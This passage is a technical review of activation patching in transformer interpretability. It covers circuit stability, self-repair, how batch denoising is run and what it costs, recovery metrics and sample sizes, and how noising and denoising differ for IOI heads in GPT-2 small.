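Other choices change the circuit even when the data stay the same. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of EAP-IG together: they combined each edge's scores by taking the median instead of the sum, and they patched in activations from the corrupted prompt instead of mean activations. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so the highest possible index was 0.36, but they shared only three edges. Changing only the patched activations gave a higher index of 0.571. A few very large scores could dominate a sum but have little effect on a median, so the two methods may reasonably favour different edges.

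The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. Either the model can reach the answer in several ways, or circuit error is too coarse a measure to separate a good circuit from a poor one. The study's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The strength of the corruption also matters. In another test on GPT-2 small, the researchers corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. They varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5. The Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Each amplitude defines a different corrupted input, so treating this variation as sampling error would be a mistake.

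### What a stability score should cover

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the stability of any circuit they present. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and they leave the choice of a principled threshold to the field. Only the one-edge circuit passes in their own bootstrap results. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for circuit size, although replacing a single edge lowers the index to 0.5 for a three-edge circuit and to 0.94 for a 30-edge circuit.

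A bootstrap captures only the variation that comes from the steps the researcher repeats. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples, but keeps the selected heads fixed. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty in the effect of those heads, not the chance that another sample would have led to different ones. Measuring that chance requires rerunning the selection. The study gives no interval for a condition with just one matched pair, because running the same pair repeatedly adds no independent prompts. A bootstrap would draw that pair every time and so show no variation.

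Another response is to leave unstable components out of the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this and proves a stability guarantee for the components that remain. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles in images, for example, the method keeps neurons that respond to teeth and drops those that respond to birds. Dropping unstable components makes sense if instability is a sign that they are spurious, but it is riskier if they are unstable because the model depends on them for only some inputs, as with head E above.

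### Self-repair as a source of real variation

A patch can have different effects on different prompts partly because later components react to it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads, mostly by replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. Later components often compensated for part of the lost effect, which is called self-repair.

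To measure it, they started from the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing else in the model reacted, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. In general,

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

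which in this example is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On ordinary text, many heads in the later layers of models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For two heads in Pythia-410M that looked repaired on average, the results for single tokens ranged from little repair to so much that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. The random choice of replacement text probably causes some of this variation, but repair also differs between prompts for reasons within the model.

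One of these is normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough.

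The other reason is that some neurons in later MLPs normally offset part of the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit drops by only 0.3. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, the researchers took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

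Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the conclusion that self-repair is inherently noisy. They argue that a later component opposes an earlier one with a fixed strength, and that ablation looks erratic only because it removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. They place every intervention on a scale, λ. At λ = 1, the earlier component has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the matched prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. Setting the activation to zero or to a dataset average gives a different λ on each prompt, while replacing it with the matched prompt's activation always gives λ = −1.

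On a task of judging statements true or false, in four models, they found that a later component's contribution follows a straight line in λ:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the earlier component, and a negative γ means that the later component opposes the earlier one. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values quite well. In GPT-2 small on IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

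This is a good argument for patching between matched prompts, as batch denoising does, but it does not show that doing so would eliminate the variation between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues fit their lines to averages over prompts at each value of λ, so an individual prompt could still have a steeper or flatter slope than the average. The amount of signal between λ = 1 and λ = −1 also differs from pair to pair, so a head with a fixed γ would have a different effect in logits on each pair.

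Compensation can occur in denoising too. If patching in a name mover's output makes "Mary" more likely, a later head that suppresses likely names may counteract this, and recovery will understate the name mover's contribution. Rushing and Nanda think the most important components usually stand out despite self-repair, but warn that it can lead researchers to include or exclude borderline ones wrongly. A larger batch makes the average more precise but does not remove this bias. It also would not help much in finding backup heads, which take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that eight known backups in GPT-2 small rank near the bottom when researchers ablate one head at a time, but near the top once they have removed the main name movers.

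### Prompts that use different circuits

A larger source of real variation is that a model may use several methods for what people regard as one task. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They saw similar dependence on templates for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. In one case, they patched a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt into another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

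The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing need not conflict with this, because they compared circuits for whole datasets. Two datasets with a similar mix of prompts can have similar averages even if the prompts within each use different circuits.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for IOI, obtained without patching. Its method traces a circuit from a single run of the model by identifying which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. The circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mostly on the order of the names, so "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" tend to produce different circuits. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes in wording. The same head could also receive different information in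 different clusters, so a head with a steady effect may not have the same function on every prompt.

A batch with only one name order would give a precise estimate for just half of the IOI prompts, and mixing both orders would give a precise average that might describe neither. The simplest remedy is to label each pair by template and name order before running the batch, then compute the head effects for each group as well as for the whole batch. If head E's effect is 0.4 in one group and 0 in the other, the group averages show the difference and require no additional patched runs.

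## Batch denoising: procedure and results over many examples

A batch experiment fills in a table with one row per head and one column per prompt pair, like the invented table for heads A, B and C. Each entry requires one patched run. Small choices about which pairs to keep, what to store and when to divide can change the result as much as the number of pairs does.

### The procedure

1. Build N matched prompt pairs. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens and differ only in the feature under study. Record each pair's template, names and name order.
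2. Run every clean and corrupted prompt without interference and compute the logit differences. Drop the pairs on which the model fails the clean prompt, and note how many there were.
3. Save every head's output from the clean runs.
4. Pick a head and run each corrupted prompt again, overwriting that head's output with the one from the prompt's own clean partner.
5. For each pair, subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one, and store the result.
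6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other head.
7. Average each row to get the head effects, and use the spread within the row to attach an interval.

Step 2 matters because if the model gets the clean prompt wrong, there is no correct answer for a patch to restore. In an arithmetic experiment on GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts and discarded those the model answered incorrectly. On IOI, the strict scoring that gave GPT-2 small 79.7% accuracy would remove about a fifth of the pairs. The head effects then describe only the prompts the model can solve. The check should also use only the unpatched runs, since dropping pairs where a patch had no effect would inflate every average.

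In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda suggests using each pair in both directions, so that each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. This is worthwhile because a head may respond more strongly to one name than to the other. Averaging over both directions also cancels a constant term in GPT-2 small that raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is a third of the total logit difference in Nanda's example. Recovery already removes this constant, because it is the same in all three runs and disappears in the subtraction.

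### What a batch costs

Each pair needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one patched run for each of the H heads, so the total is

forward passes = N × (H + 2)

For 500 pairs in GPT-2 small, the experiment takes 500 × 146 = 73,000 passes. A graphics processor can run many prompts at once, so if all 500 fit in memory, this requires only 146 calls to the model. Patching each head separately at each of 15 token positions would take 2,160 patched runs per pair instead of 144. Larger models also have more heads. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120, so 200 pairs would take just over a million passes, each requiring far more compute than a pass through GPT-2 small.

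The layers below the patched one compute exactly what they did in the corrupted run, so a program can save their results and start each patched run at the patched layer. If every layer has the same number of heads, this saves about half of the computation.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the important components sooner. The method measures each component's effect on one pair not yet used for that component, ranks the components by their average effect so far, and tests the highest-ranked ones on all the pairs. It then repeats this with the remaining components. This works well for components that have large effects on many pairs, but a head that matters on only a few may not be fully tested until much later.

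### Keeping the pair effects

The patching code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) processes a whole batch at once. For each head, it copies the clean activations into the corrupted batch so that each corrupted prompt receives the activation from the clean prompt in the same row. Shuffling one list of prompts but not the other therefore mismatches the pairs, without causing an error if all the prompts have the same length.

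The library's generic patching function also requires a metric that reduces the logits for the whole batch to a single number. For 500 pairs and 144 heads, the function returns 144 averages, so the spread across pairs is lost unless the researcher separately saves the 72,000 individual effects. One simple fix is for the metric to append the 500 logit differences to a list before returning their mean. The full table takes up less than a megabyte, and recovering it later means running the experiment again.

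The stored effects can also be summarized in more than one way. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but when they estimate effects with gradients, they average the absolute values instead. For a head that adds one logit on half the pairs and subtracts one on the other half, the first calculation gives 0 and the second gives 1. Averaging absolute values therefore detects this head, but it also gives a positive score to any head whose effects scatter around zero, so a positive score alone doesn't show a consistent effect.

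An average can also hide a head that, like head E, works on only some of the pairs. In a dataset of 120 IOI pairs built from only six names, Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded to one particular name. They note that whether such a component should count as important depends on the researcher's goal.

### Averaging recoveries or dividing totals

For each pair, the gap is the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one, and the gain is the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one. A researcher can report recovery for a batch by dividing each pair's gain by its gap and averaging the results, or by dividing the sum of the gains by the sum of the gaps. These two calculations can give very different answers. Here are three invented pairs for one head.

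| | Gap | Gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Pair 2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Pair 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Total | 7.2 | 1.3 | – |

The average recovery is (0.20 + 0.10 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.43. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 1.3 / 7.2 = 0.18, the same result as dividing the average gain by the average gap.

The two measures differ because of pair 3. The corruption hardly changed the model's answer on this pair, so a gain of 0.2 logits counts as a full recovery. Pair 3 has a third of the weight in the average of recoveries, but only 0.2 / 7.2, or about 3%, in the ratio of totals, which weights each pair by its gap. If its gain fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the average recovery would drop from 0.43 to 0.27, while the ratio of totals would drop only from 0.18 to 0.17.

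The average of recoveries measures the share of the gap that the head restores on a typical pair. It is reasonable when all the gaps are large, but the ratio of totals is safer when some are small. Another option is to exclude pairs whose gap falls below a minimum set before looking at any patched results. With a minimum of 0.5, only pairs 1 and 2 remain, and the two methods give 0.15 and 0.16.

Zhang and Nanda found the same problem with a metric from earlier work on arithmetic. Part of this metric divides the change in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the numbers, that probability was usually tiny, so the division greatly magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

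### How many pairs are enough

If s is the standard deviation of a head's pair effects and the pairs are independent, the standard error of the head effect is

SE = s / √N

This is the typical size of the sampling error. Dividing both sides by the head effect gives the relative error, which is the coefficient of variation (CV) divided by √N.

| CV | 1 pair | 25 pairs | 100 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
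| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 200% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

A CV of 0.5 is close to what Méloux and colleagues measured for many edges in GPT-2 small, although heads may differ. Going from one pair to 25 removes most of the sampling error, and going from 25 to 100 halves what is left. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 100 pairs and a CV of 0.5, a head effect of 0.20 would have an interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.22. This interval applies to a head chosen in advance, because picking the largest of 144 averages introduces a separate bias.

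For heads with effects near zero, it makes more sense to choose N so that the standard error, in logits, is well below the smallest effect worth detecting. The relative error, like the CV, is the wrong target for these heads. At a CV of 5, reaching a relative error of 5% would take 10,000 pairs, even if the head's effect is too small to matter.

The best way to compare two heads is to take the difference between their effects on each pair. In the invented table at the start, the average effect was 0.16 for head B and 0.10 for head A. The differences on the three pairs (B minus A) were −0.15, 0.15 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.11. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.39 to 0.51, and is wide partly because three pairs are too few to measure the spread well. These results cast doubt on the ranking from pair 1, which put A ahead, but they don't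 establish that B is the stronger head.

### Pairs that are not independent

The formula for the standard error assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs made by changing the names in the sentence about Mary, John and the shop share the same verb, word order and distance between the names. If a head happens to work well with that sentence, its effect will be high on all hundred pairs. The standard error will then be small, but it describes the uncertainty for this one template only.

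Suppose a researcher uses four templates with 25 pairs each, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of two pairs from the same template. With m pairs per template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a modest ρ of 0.2 gives 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The hundred pairs are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and at a CV of 0.5 the relative error is 12% instead of 5%. If the effects within a template were identical, the batch would be equivalent to only four independent pairs. A researcher with a single template cannot estimate ρ, and so could not detect the problem from the results.

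Examples can also be dependent because they share names or facts. If the 120 IOI pairs in Kramár and colleagues' dataset use every ordered choice of three names from the six, each name appears in 60 pairs. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts in both directions, which gives 290 measurements but at most 145 independent units.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single pairs. With four templates, each bootstrap resample draws four templates at random, with replacement, and includes all their pairs. Four groups are too few for a reliable interval, so 20 templates with five pairs each are better than four templates with 25 pairs each.

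### Each pair's own activation, or an average one

Step 4 patches each corrupted run with the activation from its own clean partner. *Causality ≠ Invariance* instead patches the same average activation into every corrupted run. The interventions are different, though both experiments produce an average effect.

*In-Context Fixation* compares them on the same data. In the paper's main task, Pythia-1B receives eight labelled descriptions of animals and has to label a ninth, which describes a dog. When all eight examples are labelled "cat", the model outputs "cat". The control prompt, which has corrected labels, serves as the clean prompt. The metric is the probability of "dog" rather than a logit difference.

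The study patched the whole attention output of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the final token, which replaces the output of 24 heads at once. Patching in each item's own control activation raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control run. For the mean version, the study averaged the control activations of all items except the one under test.

| Patched activation | Recovery | 95% interval |
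|---|---|---|
| The item's own | 98.4% | 84.2–111.7% |
| Average over other items | 108.1% | 91.4–123.5% |

The intervals overlap a good deal, but both versions used the same items, so the right test compares them item by item. In that test, the study found that the 9.7-point difference was clear (p < 0.0001). It concludes that mean patching has a small upward bias.

Part of this bias may come from the way the study calculates recovery. Suppose two items have gaps of 0.2 and 0.6, and patching each item's own activation closes both gaps completely, so both recoveries are 100%. Now suppose the average activation raises the probability by 0.4 on both items. The average gain is the same, but the recoveries are 200% and 67%, which average to 133%. The study excluded gaps below 0.01, which removed only three of its 400 observations. A tenth of the gaps were about 0.20 or smaller, while the mean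 gap was 0.39. Comparing the average probability of "dog" under the two methods would show how much of the bias remains without dividing by the gap.

The published averages allow this check for paired patching. They give (0.431 − 0.048) / (0.443 − 0.048) = 97.0%, close to the reported 98.4%, so the choice of calculation made little difference in this case.

Mean patching works this well partly because "dog" is the right answer to every item in the experiment, so an average over control runs still encodes "dog". The small difference on Pythia-1B therefore doesn't show that the two methods are interchangeable on IOI, where the answer changes from pair to pair. The study credits Zhang and Nanda with recommending paired patching over mean patching, but their recommendations are about how to corrupt the prompt, which metric to use and whether to patch several layers together.

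### What the fixation intervals cover

The 400 observations come from 20 random seeds, each of which shuffles the same eight examples into a different order. The study computed its intervals by resampling whole seeds 5,000 times, which is the right way to handle observations that share an order. But the intervals only describe how much the result depends on the order of the examples, because resampling seeds changes neither the examples nor the test items. Another set of animals, or another task, could give a result outside these intervals.

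The order alone makes a visible difference. The study also ranked all 560 sets of three layers, apparently using no more than five of the 20 seeds. In that ranking, the same three layers had a recovery of 113.5%, about 15 percentage points above the main result.

The experiment on individual heads used the same kind of patch. The four heads that together restored 87.6% of the gap are in layers 7, 8 and 10. Patching the top eight restored 129.8%, overshooting the control run. None of the top eight is in layer 11, although patching that whole layer restored 42.4% of the gap. The effects of layer 11's eight heads may each be too small to rank highly but still add up to a large one. A researcher who looked only at the top-ranked heads would miss a layer like this, no matter how many pairs they averaged over.

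### The same batch with a different corruption

Even when averaging over a batch, researchers must still choose how the two prompts in each pair should differ. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran the Greater-Than task on GPT-2 small with 300 prompts and two kinds of corruption. In one, they replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01, so that almost any later year is a valid answer. In the other, they kept the prompt and added random Gaussian noise to the embedding of those digits, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They detected heads with the same two-standard-deviation threshold as on IOI.

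The table lists the heads with positive effects, where 7.10 means head 10 in layer 7. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from the clean run's.

| Metric | Digits replaced | Noise added | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 3 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 | 2 |
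| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 | 3 |

Zhang and Nanda describe the sets as "mostly disjoint", which is a little strong for the logit difference, where three of the five heads are in both sets. Heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear in every list. But with the other two metrics, noise identifies four or five heads that replacement does not. Head 8.11, which earlier work had also found with more sophisticated methods, never appears under noise.

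With 300 prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain much of this, though Zhang and Nanda report no confidence intervals and the cut-off may exaggerate small differences. Their preferred explanation is that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so its heads stop working normally. They tested this on 500 IOI prompts. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise added, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the correct one and 0.21 on the other. After replacement, they attended to the name that had become correct, as on any IOI prompt.

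Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers. This brought back the full clean logit difference (a recovery of 1.04) when they had corrupted the prompt by replacing the name, but the recovery was only 0.49 when they had used noise. This is good evidence that noise damages more than the information a researcher means to remove, and it supports Zhang and Nanda's advice to replace tokens where possible.

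However, it is hard to predict which corruption will give the stronger peaks. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of MLP layers gave peaks two to five times higher under noise than under replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper. Some results hold under both corruptions. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, two heads in the last layer stood out under both corruptions and all three metrics, over 200 prompts. Running a second batch with a different corruption takes little compute and shows which heads stand out under both.

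### Estimating the whole table with gradients

For a very large model, a million forward passes may be out of the question. Attribution patching, which EAP applies to edges, estimates all the head effects for a pair at once. Nanda treats the patch as a small change to the corrupted run and asks how the metric would respond if the model were linear. For a head with output z and a metric m,

estimated effect = (z_clean − z_corrupted) · ∂m/∂z

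The gradient ∂m/∂z comes from the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if a head's output had only two numbers, which changed by 1 and −2 between the runs and had gradients of 0.5 and 0.1, the estimated effect would be 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × 0.1 = 0.3 logits.

One clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass provide the estimates for every head. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each pair takes about as much as four, regardless of the number of heads. For 200 pairs in Llama-3.1-70B, that equals 800 forward passes instead of about a million.

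Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream, and recommends it for generating hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues likewise use the estimates to rank the components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. Patching the top 50 heads of Llama-3.1-70B on all 200 pairs would add 10,000 passes, about 1% of the number needed for the full table.

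Real patching identifies heads that the estimate overrates, but it does not recover heads that the estimate missed. Kramár and colleagues trace some of these misses to cancellation. For example, if a head adds 1.0 logit directly but causes later components to subtract 0.9, its true effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated effect is 0.01, and the head drops far down the ranking. They found that this error depends on the particular prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces it, even though it comes from the estimation method and not from the sampling of prompts.

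Kramár and colleagues found another kind of false negative when they patched a head's queries or keys separately. Attention weights stay between 0 and 1, and near these limits the gradient is close to zero, so it can miss the effect of a large change. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only after that step, removes much of this error. Their study used noising, so the results may not carry over exactly to denoising.

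In the closest test on a large model, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching for the individual heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to complete abstract patterns, such as by following "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk".

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of effects | .983 |
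| Spearman correlation of ranks | .60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations differ because a few heads with very large effects can push the Pearson correlation close to 1, while the Spearman correlation gives every head the same weight. Most of the 5,120 heads probably have effects near zero, where tiny errors are enough to reorder them. The overlaps are more informative for finding the strongest heads, and the method found 19 of the top 20. The full ranking is much less reliable, and Pinier and colleagues say that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

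They checked only this one model, and both methods used a head's mean clean activation, not the activation from a matched prompt. The agreement therefore does not establish that attribution patching would match paired denoising as well. In the linear approximation, the difference between the paired effect and the mean-activation effect is

(1/N) Σ_i (z_i − z̄) · g_i

where z_i is the head's clean output for pair i, z̄ is its average and g_i is the gradient for that pair. The sum is zero if the gradient is the same for every pair. It can be large if the head's output and the gradient both change with the answer, as they do for a name mover. The answer also changed between the patterns in this task, so a head that carries one particular word could score low under both of the methods that Pinier and colleagues compared and high under paired denoising.

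### One pair against the batch

None of these studies denoises the same heads on the same task with both single pairs and a batch and compares the resulting head effects. Kramár and colleagues come closest, having tested Pythia models on single prompts and on larger sets, including a single IOI pair and the 120-pair version. But they measured how many forward passes each search method needed to find the most important components, and did not report whether these components were the same for the single pair and the batch. They chose single pairs for many experiments because the true effects take less computation and a suitable set of prompts is not always available.

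A researcher who has stored the full table of pair effects can compare single-pair results with the batch without running the model again. Each column holds the effects from one pair. For each column, the researcher averages the other columns and counts how many of the top five heads the column and the average share. Leaving the column out of the average keeps the pair from being compared partly with itself. If most columns share four or five heads with the rest of the batch, one pair would have been a good guide to that task. If the typical overlap is one or two, it would not have been, and sorting the columns by template and name order may show whether the disagreement comes from a few unusual pairs or from distinct groups of prompts.

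## Causal theory: what averaging over examples cannot correct

A head can have a denoising effect of zero on every prompt pair even though the model cannot do the task without it. Averaging over more pairs does not correct this, because the average is still zero. The effect can be zero because denoising restores one head and leaves the rest of the model corrupted, and some heads only have an effect in combination with others.

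### Two heads and one output

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with a toy circuit in which two heads, A and B, determine one output. Suppose the output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

In an AND arrangement, the output is 1 only if heads A and B both have their clean activations. Denoising just one head changes nothing because the other is still corrupted. Noising either head takes the output from 1 to 0.

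In an OR arrangement, one clean head is enough to produce the full output. Denoising either head therefore restores the output completely, and noising either head alone changes nothing because the other still has its clean activation.

The effects of two heads can also add, with each head contributing 0.5 regardless of the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an ADDER gate.

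| Arrangement | Gain from denoising one head | Loss from noising one head |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model uses the AND arrangement on a thousand pairs, denoising head A has zero effect on every pair. The result has no sampling variation, but it still misses a head that the model's output depends on.

Averaging can also hide how components combine. If the model uses AND on half the pairs and OR on the other half, the average effect is 0.5 in both directions, the same as for a simple sum.

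Real heads usually fall between these cases. In the fruit-list experiment, for example, the two heads together recovered far more of the gap than the sum of their separate recoveries, which is a partial AND.

### The interaction term

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between noising and denoising. For one head and one prompt pair, the model has four possible outputs, because the head and the rest of the model can each be in a clean or corrupted state.

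| | Rest clean | Rest corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Head clean | clean run | denoised run |
| Head corrupted | noised run | corrupted run |

Here "the rest" means everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer. The later layers compute new values in all four runs. The two effects are

denoising effect = denoised − corrupted

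noising effect = clean − noised

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction term:

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

It follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For a head in the AND toy, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. For the OR toy, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the simple sum, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

In the invented IOI example from the first section, the head contributes 1.0 logit when the rest of the model is corrupted (the denoising effect) but only 0.4 when the rest is clean (the noising effect), so the interaction is −0.6.

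These formulas only add and subtract outputs, so they also hold for averages over a batch. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the average interaction, but it doesn't bring the denoising effect closer to the noising effect.

The names of these quantities vary across the literature on causal mediation, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Following the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. "Natural indirect effect" can therefore mean denoising in one paper and noising in another, and readers can only be sure which is meant by checking the formula.

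The word "pure" can also mislead, because neither the denoising effect nor the noising effect measures what a head does independently of the rest of the model. The denoising effect depends on the corrupted state of the rest of the model just as much as the noising effect depends on its clean state.

### Distance and curvature

The layers after a head receive the sum of the head's output and everything that bypasses it. If these layers were affine, meaning they only multiplied their input by constants and added constants, a given change in the head's output would have the same effect from any starting point. Noising and denoising would then give the same estimate of the head's effect, and the interaction would be zero.

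If the later layers are nonlinear, a head's measured effect depends on whether patching starts from the corrupted or the clean run. In a toy model, the head's output and the bypass are single numbers, both 0 in the corrupted run, and the later layers square their sum. If both numbers are 1 in the clean run, denoising the head gives 1² − 0² = 1 and noising it gives 2² − 1² = 3, so the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 2. If both clean values are only 0.5, which halves their distance from the corrupted values, the effects are 0.25 and 0.75 and the interaction falls to 0.5, a quarter of its earlier value.

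Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ · H̄ · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if δ_M, δ_B, or H̄ is zero.

A greater distance makes a large interaction possible but doesn't guarantee one, since the curvature may be slight or may cancel out along the path. However, when the researchers gradually moved the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted one for six IOI heads in GPT-2 small, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

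Transformers get their curvature from attention weights, normalisation and MLPs. Artificial models may have much less of it. Researchers use Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, to build models for checking whether a search method finds a known circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 of these models and found almost no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that does well on such models may still fail on GPT-2.

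### A thousand IOI pairs in both directions

To measure the interaction in a real model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues denoised and noised every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI pairs. Each corrupted prompt kept the template of its clean partner but had three new random names. The table shows some of the heads from the circuit Wang and colleagues found, where 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9. Effects are in logits, and ranks are out of 144.

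| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 8.6 | Redirects the name movers | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
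| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect this, using information from previous-token heads. Negative name movers write in the direction opposite to the name they attend to.

In the same model, denoising ranks the three main name movers highest, but noising ranks two of them, heads 9.9 and 9.6, twelfth and third from last. A researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that 9.6 works against the right answer.

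Denoising does just as badly with the circuit's nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads). All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. Eight of the nine have denoising effects within 0.02 logits of zero.

More pairs would not change this. The interaction of head 9.9 is near −2.3, with a 95% interval of ±0.066. A million pairs would narrow the interval to about ±0.002, but the value would stay near −2.3. The batch is still necessary because individual pairs vary. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

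### Why these heads interact

The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains much of this pattern. If the clean prompt is about Mary and John, its corrupted partner might be about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Patching a clean induction head into that run restores the information that the second name is the repeated one. The name movers may then attend more to the first name, but that name is Alice, so even a patch that works well can hardly raise the logit of "Mary" above that of "John". This is an AND arrangement, since the model needs both the information about repetition and a prompt that contains the right names.

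Whether denoising finds the heads that help detect the repetition depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Denoising missed them when the corrupted prompt had random names, but they stood out in the TransformerLens notebook, where both prompts in a pair use the same two names.

The name movers have the opposite problem. In a clean run, 9.9 promotes "Mary", and the negative name mover 10.7 attends back to "Mary" in the prompt and lowers its logit. Noising 9.9 removes its boost to "Mary" but also weakens 10.7's suppression, so the net drop is small. The corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for 10.7 to attend to, so 10.7 offsets less of the boost from denoising 9.9.

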